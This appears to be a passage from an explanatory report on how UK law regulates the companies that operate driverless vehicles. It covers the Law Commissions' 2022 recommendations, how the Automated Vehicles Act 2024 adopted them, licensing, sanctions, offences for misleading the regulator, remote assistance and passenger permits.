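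If the car park admitted only self-parking vehicles, staff and specially screened visitors, it would not be a public place. The company would then need neither an authorised feature nor a licence. Workplace safety law and the occupier's ordinary liability for its premises would apply instead.

### Sanctions, inspections and the five-year licence

Once a service was running, the police, vehicle examiners and members of the public could complain to the in-use regulator. If the regulator found that an operator had broken its licence conditions, it could use any of seven sanctions:

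- informal and formal warnings
- civil penalties
- redress orders, which make the company compensate people affected by a breach
- compliance orders, which require it to put a problem right
- suspension of the licence
- withdrawal of the licence
- a recommendation to attend a restorative conference, where senior managers might meet an injured person or a bereaved family

These sanctions match those for ASDEs, which 58 of 68 respondents had supported in full. Redress orders are for wider harm, because insurers would compensate crash victims. For instance, if automated vehicles repeatedly misused bus lanes, an order could compensate bus passengers for their longer journeys.

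Compliance orders are central to the scheme, and the Commissions expected the most serious penalties to fall on companies that failed to respond to one. For technical problems, an order would specify the result and let the company choose the method. Developers had pointed out that a regulator might demand a software change when a better sensor or a different route would work as well, and that the change might break something else.

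To help the regulator use these powers well, operators would have to provide the information it requests, including data comparing their safety with that of conventional vehicles. The regulator could also enter a remote operations centre to check whether staff were following the system described in the safety case. This partly addresses PACTS and TRL's concern about systems that exist only on paper.

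A licence would last five years at first, and ministers could change that period through secondary legislation. Vehicle authorisation has no time limit, because buyers need to know they can keep using their vehicles. But an operator's work continues from day to day, and regulators expected to learn a lot about it, so the Commissions wanted a chance to revise the licence conditions. They also wanted to give a company that has invested in a service a reasonable time to run it before the rules change.

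### Why the operator is not a driver in criminal law

When a self-driving feature breaks a traffic rule, the ASDE is responsible for it "as a regulatory matter", as the barrister McCormick put it in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022). The operator does not steer or brake, and the Commissions did not think a court would regard it as a driver, so they saw no need to give it special immunity from driving offences.

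However, some motoring offences do not depend on driving. A person who "uses" a vehicle without insurance or in a dangerous condition commits an offence. An operator that owns its vehicles and runs them for its own business would probably count as a user. Other liabilities fall on the registered keeper. An operator that oversees somebody else's car may escape both kinds of liability, which is one reason the Commissions did not want to rely on criminal law alone.

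The Law Commissions used parking to show how ordinary penalties and the regulator's sanctions would work together. Suppose an operator is the registered keeper of a driverless van that stops on a yellow line. The operator receives a parking ticket and pays it, as any keeper would. If its vans do this all over town and people complain about congestion, the problem goes to the regulator, because the licence would probably forbid the operator from disrupting traffic. The regulator can issue a compliance order, and further breaches could lead to redress orders or higher civil penalties. Without these sanctions, a large company might treat parking tickets as a business expense.

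### Misleading the regulator

The Commissions wanted companies to learn from mistakes without fear of prosecution, but made an exception for companies that mislead regulators. In 2020 they had proposed new offences for ASDEs only. Of 73 respondents, 49 agreed, 23 gave another answer and one, Oxbotica, disagreed.

In Recommendation 65, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission extended these offences to operators because regulators would rely on operators' safety cases too. A company might understate how often its vehicles need help and overstate how many assistants it will employ. Either could be dangerous, and together they could leave vehicles waiting with no assistant available.

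An operator would commit an offence if it withheld safety-relevant information, or gave false or misleading information, when applying for a licence or answering a regulator's later request. The prosecution would not have to prove that the operator knew it had done so, but the operator would have a defence if it showed that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

The person who signed the safety case would face the same liability, with the same defence. Other senior managers would be guilty only if they consented to the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. The Commissions proposed no new offence for junior employees, because deliberate lying for gain is already fraud and an employee who merely stays silent may fear losing their job.

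Some consultees wanted a continuing duty to disclose safety problems as they emerged. The Commissions thought this too burdensome and preferred that regulators regularly ask general questions, such as whether the company knew of any other safety concerns. An operator that discovered a problem the day after answering could therefore stay silent until the next request without committing one of these offences, although its licence might require it to report incidents.

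A more serious, aggravated offence would apply if the deception related to an increased risk of a certain type of incident, an incident of that type then happened, and it killed or seriously injured someone. Suppose a developer hides two tests in which its sensors performed badly at night, one involving a cyclist and the other a pedestrian. If the same fault later causes a car to hit a tree in the dark, killing the people inside, the aggravated offence would apply even though neither test involved a tree. It would not apply to a death in daylight.

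Mobileye and another developer, Five AI, objected that this punishes bad luck, because two companies could tell the same lie but only one might have a fatal crash. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, agreed that this was irrational but considered it part of human moral instinct. The Commissions kept the offence partly because, without it, a death would create pressure to prosecute for manslaughter, which they thought too general and uncertain. They left the maximum penalties to the government.

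## What the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted and what it left to regulations

In August 2022 the government committed to a legal framework based on the Law Commissions' recommendations, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. Parliament set out the criminal offences and most of the enforcement powers in detail in the Act, but included much less detail about the operator's licence. Sections 12 and 13 let the Secretary of State for Transport create the licensing scheme later, through regulations. At the end of 2025 the government was still gathering evidence on what those regulations should contain.

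### A power to license operators

Under section 12, the Secretary of State "may" make regulations that license NUIC operators, impose requirements on them and set up a public register. This power is optional, whereas section 6 obliges the Secretary of State to make sure that every authorised vehicle has an ASDE. In practice the choice is limited, because a minister who made no regulations would keep fully driverless services off the road. Once the Act's main offence is in force, nobody may let a vehicle travel in public with no one able to control it unless a licensed operator oversees the journey, and there can be no licensed operators without regulations.

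Any regulations must pursue two objectives. The first is that the operator should have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. This is close to what the 2022 report called oversight, since it does not require anyone to watch the road. The second is that the operator should be of good repute, have good financial standing and be able to meet the requirements placed on it competently. The Commissions wanted applicants to pass these three tests and a fourth, having an operating centre in Great Britain, which is not in the Act.

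The objectives bind ministers fairly loosely, because the regulations need to secure them only so far as the Secretary of State considers "reasonably practicable". Anyone challenging weak regulations in court would probably have to show that the minister's judgement was unreasonable, not just that a stricter rule was possible.

The Act also gives "overseen" a technical meaning. An operator oversees a journey if the licensing requirements apply to the operator for that journey, whether or not its staff do their job. If a driverless taxi sends a request for help and nobody answers for an hour, the operator has still overseen the journey, so the taxi's user does not commit an offence because of the operator's failure. The regulator would take up that failure with the operator.

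The definition of a NUIC journey can cover a trip with a user-in-charge at the wheel. It applies if the vehicle has an authorised NUIC feature and, at some point in the journey, either that feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. Suppose a woman's car has one feature for motorways and a NUIC feature for parking. On the motorway she is a user-in-charge, so she is not controlling the car, and her trip fits the literal definition because the car also has the parking feature. She commits no offence, because she could take control. But unless the regulations specify when an operator's duties begin, a car park company acting as the operator could become responsible for problems on the motorway.

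### The offence of having neither a driver nor a licensed operator

Section 53 implements Recommendation 50 by adding an offence to the Road Traffic Act 1988. A person commits it by using a vehicle in public, or causing or permitting someone else to use it, while nobody is controlling the vehicle or in a position to do so. There is no offence if an authorised NUIC feature is engaged for all of that time and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone.

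The Commissions had left the courts to decide whether a passenger who orders a driverless taxi is "using" it. The Act does not settle this, but it gives a defence to people who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey lacked an authorised feature or a licensed operator. Most passengers could rely on this defence, but a fleet manager who never checked the operator's licence probably could not.

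As worded, the offence is narrower than the Commissions proposed. They wanted the feature to be authorised for the conditions at the time. Section 53 requires an authorised NUIC feature but does not mention conditions, so a pod authorised only for daylight could travel at night without its user committing this offence. The police could still seize the pod if they reasonably suspected that it was somewhere hazardous or was endangering the public, but only once ministers have made regulations on what happens to seized vehicles. The Act also exempts some vehicles that are not mainly for carrying people or goods, such as a driverless sweeper in a public car park, as long as they stay off the road.

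### Information, sanctions and inspections

The Act's enforcement powers apply to both ASDEs and operators. The Secretary of State can issue an "information notice" to demand documents or data, or an "interview notice" to require the company to produce someone to answer questions. That person could be a remote assistant attending by video link from another country. Ignoring a notice is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years.

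The offences of misleading the regulator closely follow the 2022 report, and the Act sets the penalties, which the Commissions had left open. Giving false safety information, or failing to give information the rules require, carries up to five years in prison. The aggravated offence, which applies when someone dies or is seriously injured, carries up to 14 years. Regulations may require each operator to nominate an individual who shares liability for its information. The Commissions had given that role to the person who signed the safety case.

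The regulations could also go further than the Commissions, who rejected a continuing duty to disclose safety problems. The Act lets ministers include reporting duties in the licensing regulations, and an operator that fails to report safety information as those duties require commits an offence. Under such duties, an operator might have to report a fault it discovered after answering the regulator's questions.

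The aggravated offence covers only incidents in which an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. If an operator lied about the quality of its remote driving link and a van then killed someone while a remote driver was steering it, the aggravated offence would normally not apply, though the operator could still face the basic offence.

The Act itself provides for three civil sanctions: compliance notices, redress notices and monetary penalties. A redress notice can deal with mere "inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. Companies can appeal to a tribunal. Ministers must set the maximum penalty in regulations, and may base it on a company's turnover. The Act leaves the suspension and withdrawal of operators' licences to regulations, and does not provide for the restorative conferences that the Commissions suggested.

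The Act also partly addresses the concern that an ASDE and a separate operator would blame each other. If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the regulator can act against the ASDE unless the operator's breach of the requirements placed on it "wholly caused" the violation. Suppose an assistant breaches the operator's licence conditions by sending a delivery pod down a bus lane, but the pod's software should have rejected the route. The assistant's mistake is only part of the cause, so the regulator can act against both companies.

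The Act gives officials weaker inspection powers than the 2022 report recommended, because they need a warrant to enter a remote operations centre. To get one, they must show that the company has ignored an information notice or probably would, that a notice has failed to produce the information, or that the matter is too urgent for a notice. They could not get a warrant for a routine visit, such as one to count the assistants on a night shift, although the regulations might make access a condition of the licence.

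Vehicle examiners get broader powers at the roadside. They can test an automated vehicle for compliance with the licensing regulations, read its electronic data and prohibit the use of its self-driving features. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

| 2022 recommendation | Outcome | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crime to run a vehicle with no driver, user-in-charge or licensed operator | Adopted, with changes | Section 53 has no test of authorised conditions |
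| Good repute, finance and competence | Adopted as objectives | Regulations will set the tests |
| Safety case and safety management system | Left to regulations | No mention for operators |
| Operating centre in Great Britain | Left to regulations | No mention |
| Five-year licence | Left to regulations | No period set |
| Minister chooses the licensing body | Adopted | Regulations may give functions to traffic commissioners |
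| Seven sanctions | Partly adopted | Three are in the Act; regulations may cover suspension and withdrawal |
| Offences of misleading the regulator | Adopted | Maximum sentences of 5 and 14 years |
| Entry to operations centres | Altered | Officials need a warrant |
| Interim passenger permits | Adopted, with changes | No advisory panel has to agree |

### Why the government left the details to regulations

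While Parliament was considering the bill, the government explained its plans in policy notes, *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024). The bill contained 35 powers to make further rules or guidance. The government argued that the industry was changing too fast for Parliament to fix the details in an Act, and it expected to revise the operator regulations several times.

It also indicated what the first version might contain. Applicants might have to cover much the same topics as the 2022 report's safety case, although in these passages the government used "safety case" only for the ASDE's application. An operator with a remote centre might have to state its ratio of staff to vehicles. The government repeated the Commissions' reasons for a British operating centre and noted the five-year term they had proposed, but did not commit to either.

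Ministers can let the traffic commissioners handle licences and issue civil sanctions. In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government said it wanted the flexibility to align the licensing of automated and conventional vehicles. In its policy notes it expected, as the Commissions did, that involving the commissioners would make sense only once licensing became routine.

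The argument for flexibility is convincing for staffing ratios, because nobody knew in 2024 how many vehicles one assistant could safely support. It is less convincing for the operating centre's location, because better driving software will not make a foreign centre easier for British regulators to inspect.

Parliament will also have limited control over the regulations. Those that set operators' duties follow the "negative procedure", so they become law unless either House votes to annul them. Those that set the maximum monetary penalty for an operator need both Houses to approve them first. Ministers must consult representative organisations before making either set.

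### The call for evidence

The government had planned to consult on the operator regulations during 2024 and 2025 and to put the first ones before Parliament in 2025 to 2026, but it fell behind. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) was a call for evidence, which comes before a consultation on draft rules. It ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, and 26 of its questions were about operators.

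Some of these questions concern the details of the tests in section 12. On good repute, the Department suggested considering whether an applicant had misled regulators or disobeyed their directions anywhere in the world, which would matter for a company that already runs driverless taxis in the United States. On finance, it suggested checking for insolvency, debts and audited accounts, and warned that the requirements should not discourage new entrants.

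The Department also asked what training, health checks, qualifications and vetting remote assistants should have, whether the rules should limit their working hours, and what should determine how many vehicles each may support at once. The Commissions had wanted each operator to justify its own arrangements, so a national limit on hours or vehicles would be a clear change of approach. It would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count vehicles and assistants more easily than judge an operator's justification.

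The Department expected some operators to contract out maintenance, data management or even remote operations, and asked what restrictions to impose. The operator would keep ultimate legal responsibility. None of the Department's 26 questions covered whether remote staff must work in Great Britain, how long a licence should last or which body should grant it. The Department said it was concentrating on areas where it needed more evidence, so it may have thought the 2022 report sufficient on these points. But the location of staff matters more if an operator can hire a foreign contractor, because a British search warrant cannot authorise a search of the contractor's offices abroad, even though an interview notice can cover its staff.

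*Driverless trucks and vans*, by the law firm Weightmans, points out that lorry drivers already work within an established system of operator licensing. The Department intends the new licence to supplement that system, so a company with driverless lorries could face two sets of checks on its reputation, finances, maintenance and loading. The Department asked which lorry rules to remove, replace or amend, and whether companies expected to run driverless and conventional lorries together. Many of those who favoured the traffic commissioners in the earlier consultation had assumed they would. The lorry scheme does not cover small delivery vans, so the new licence would be their first.

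The Department asked how operators of passenger services and the authorities should prevent and respond to crimes inside a vehicle, such as sexual assault. The 2022 report had concentrated on passengers who needed information or help after an incident. A passenger under attack needs someone to notice quickly, which may require cameras or an alarm, and more monitoring than the driving requires.

### Whether remote assistance is safety-critical

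The Department for Transport wrote that remote assistance tasks "should not be safety critical" and that the automated driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Commissions had warned that a remote assistant could cause a serious accident, for example by mistaking a bag of concrete for an empty bag.

The two positions are compatible if the Department was stating a design rule. Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A vehicle that needed an assistant to save it from a collision would therefore not be travelling autonomously. So the system should request help only when a wrong answer cannot hurt anyone.

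This rule is hard to follow for the bag because the vehicle cannot reliably check the assistant's answer. To make that answer harmless, the vehicle would have to refuse to drive over anything it could not identify itself. It would then have to go around the bag or wait for someone to move it, causing more of the blocked lanes that operators are supposed to prevent.

The Department's own questions are also hard to reconcile with the rule, because there would be less reason to check assistants' health or limit their hours if they could never affect safety. Good software can make assistance less critical to safety but cannot always remove the danger, so the regulations should probably assume that some wrong answers from assistants will cause harm.

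### Remote driving within a licensed journey

The Commissions had left a possible gap in the law on pure remote driving, and the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government separately on the subject in 2023. The Department used that advice as existing evidence and asked operators for information it still lacked.

It described three uses of remote driving, each more ambitious than the last. A remote driver might move a broken-down vehicle to the side of the road at low speed, or briefly take over, perhaps with passengers on board, when the system cannot get past an obstacle even with advice. Remote driving might also be a routine part of the service, as when a lorry drives itself on motorways and a remote driver takes it along smaller roads to a depot. The Department asked when each use should be allowed, what training and working hours remote drivers should have, and how to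 assess their equipment, which might not go through the approval process for controls inside a vehicle.

The Act can cover all three uses, because a NUIC journey includes one where nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. But the vehicle must have an authorised NUIC feature, so a company that drives ordinary vans entirely remotely still needs no operator's licence. Nor does it commit the section 53 offence, because somebody is controlling the van.

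If the connection drops while a remotely driven van is moving with its self-driving feature off, nobody is in a position to control it. Read literally, section 53 then applies, and the user would have to prove that they could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. A safer design would have the van stop itself or engage its NUIC feature as soon as it lost the connection.

### Passenger permits and local consent

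Part 5 of the Act adopts the interim passenger permit, which exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law. Each permit specifies the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. The operator regulations may require a licensed operator to hold one before carrying passengers.

Parliament relaxed some of the Commissions' proposals. Ministers must consider whether a service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, but they do not need an advisory panel to agree that it will. Permit holders must publish reports on accessibility and passenger safety, though the Act does not require annual reports. Regulations may limit how long permits last and allow renewals, whereas the Commissions suggested three years with no automatic renewal.

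Under the Act, as in the 2022 report, licensing authorities can block taxi-like services by refusing consent, and franchising bodies can do the same for bus-like ones. But an authority counts as having consented if it does not reply within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. A small council with few transport staff could therefore lose its veto by missing the deadline.

The emergency services have less power. Ministers must consult any emergency services that a permit is likely to affect substantially, but do not need their agreement. In London, local consent might make up for this. Transport for London (TfL) licenses taxis and private hire and also franchises buses, so it can refuse consent for both kinds of service. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion, accessibility, passenger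 safety and interaction with the emergency services among its criteria for consent. If TfL used such criteria, it could refuse consent because driverless taxis were likely to obstruct fire engines, even if ministers had consulted the fire brigade and decided to go ahead.

### Where implementation stands

Sections 12 and 13 did not come into force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law. They take effect only on a day that the Secretary of State appoints, and an official copy of that chapter from August 2024 marks both as "prospective". In *Automated Vehicles Act*, written after the Act passed, Ben Gardner of the law firm Shoosmiths described it as a framework that needed further regulations before companies could deploy vehicles widely.

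An earlier step, parliamentary approval of the Statement of Safety Principles, was also unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The statement sets the standard for judging whether a vehicle drives safely enough, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses have approved it. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published by the transport technology association ITS UK on 10 September, supported the draft statement as a sensible foundation. Until the statement takes effect, no vehicle can have an authorised NUIC feature, so operators have no NUIC journeys to oversee.

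Passenger pilots do not have to wait for all of this, because the Act allows permits for vehicles on trial that do not depend on the vehicle's authorisation or on an operator's licence. In December 2025 the Department still described the permit scheme as forthcoming and named existing taxi, private hire and bus licensing as the other routes. A permit exempts a service only from those licensing laws. The rest of road traffic law still applies, so a company running a pilot before authorisation begins needs someone who can control the vehicle, on board or remotely.
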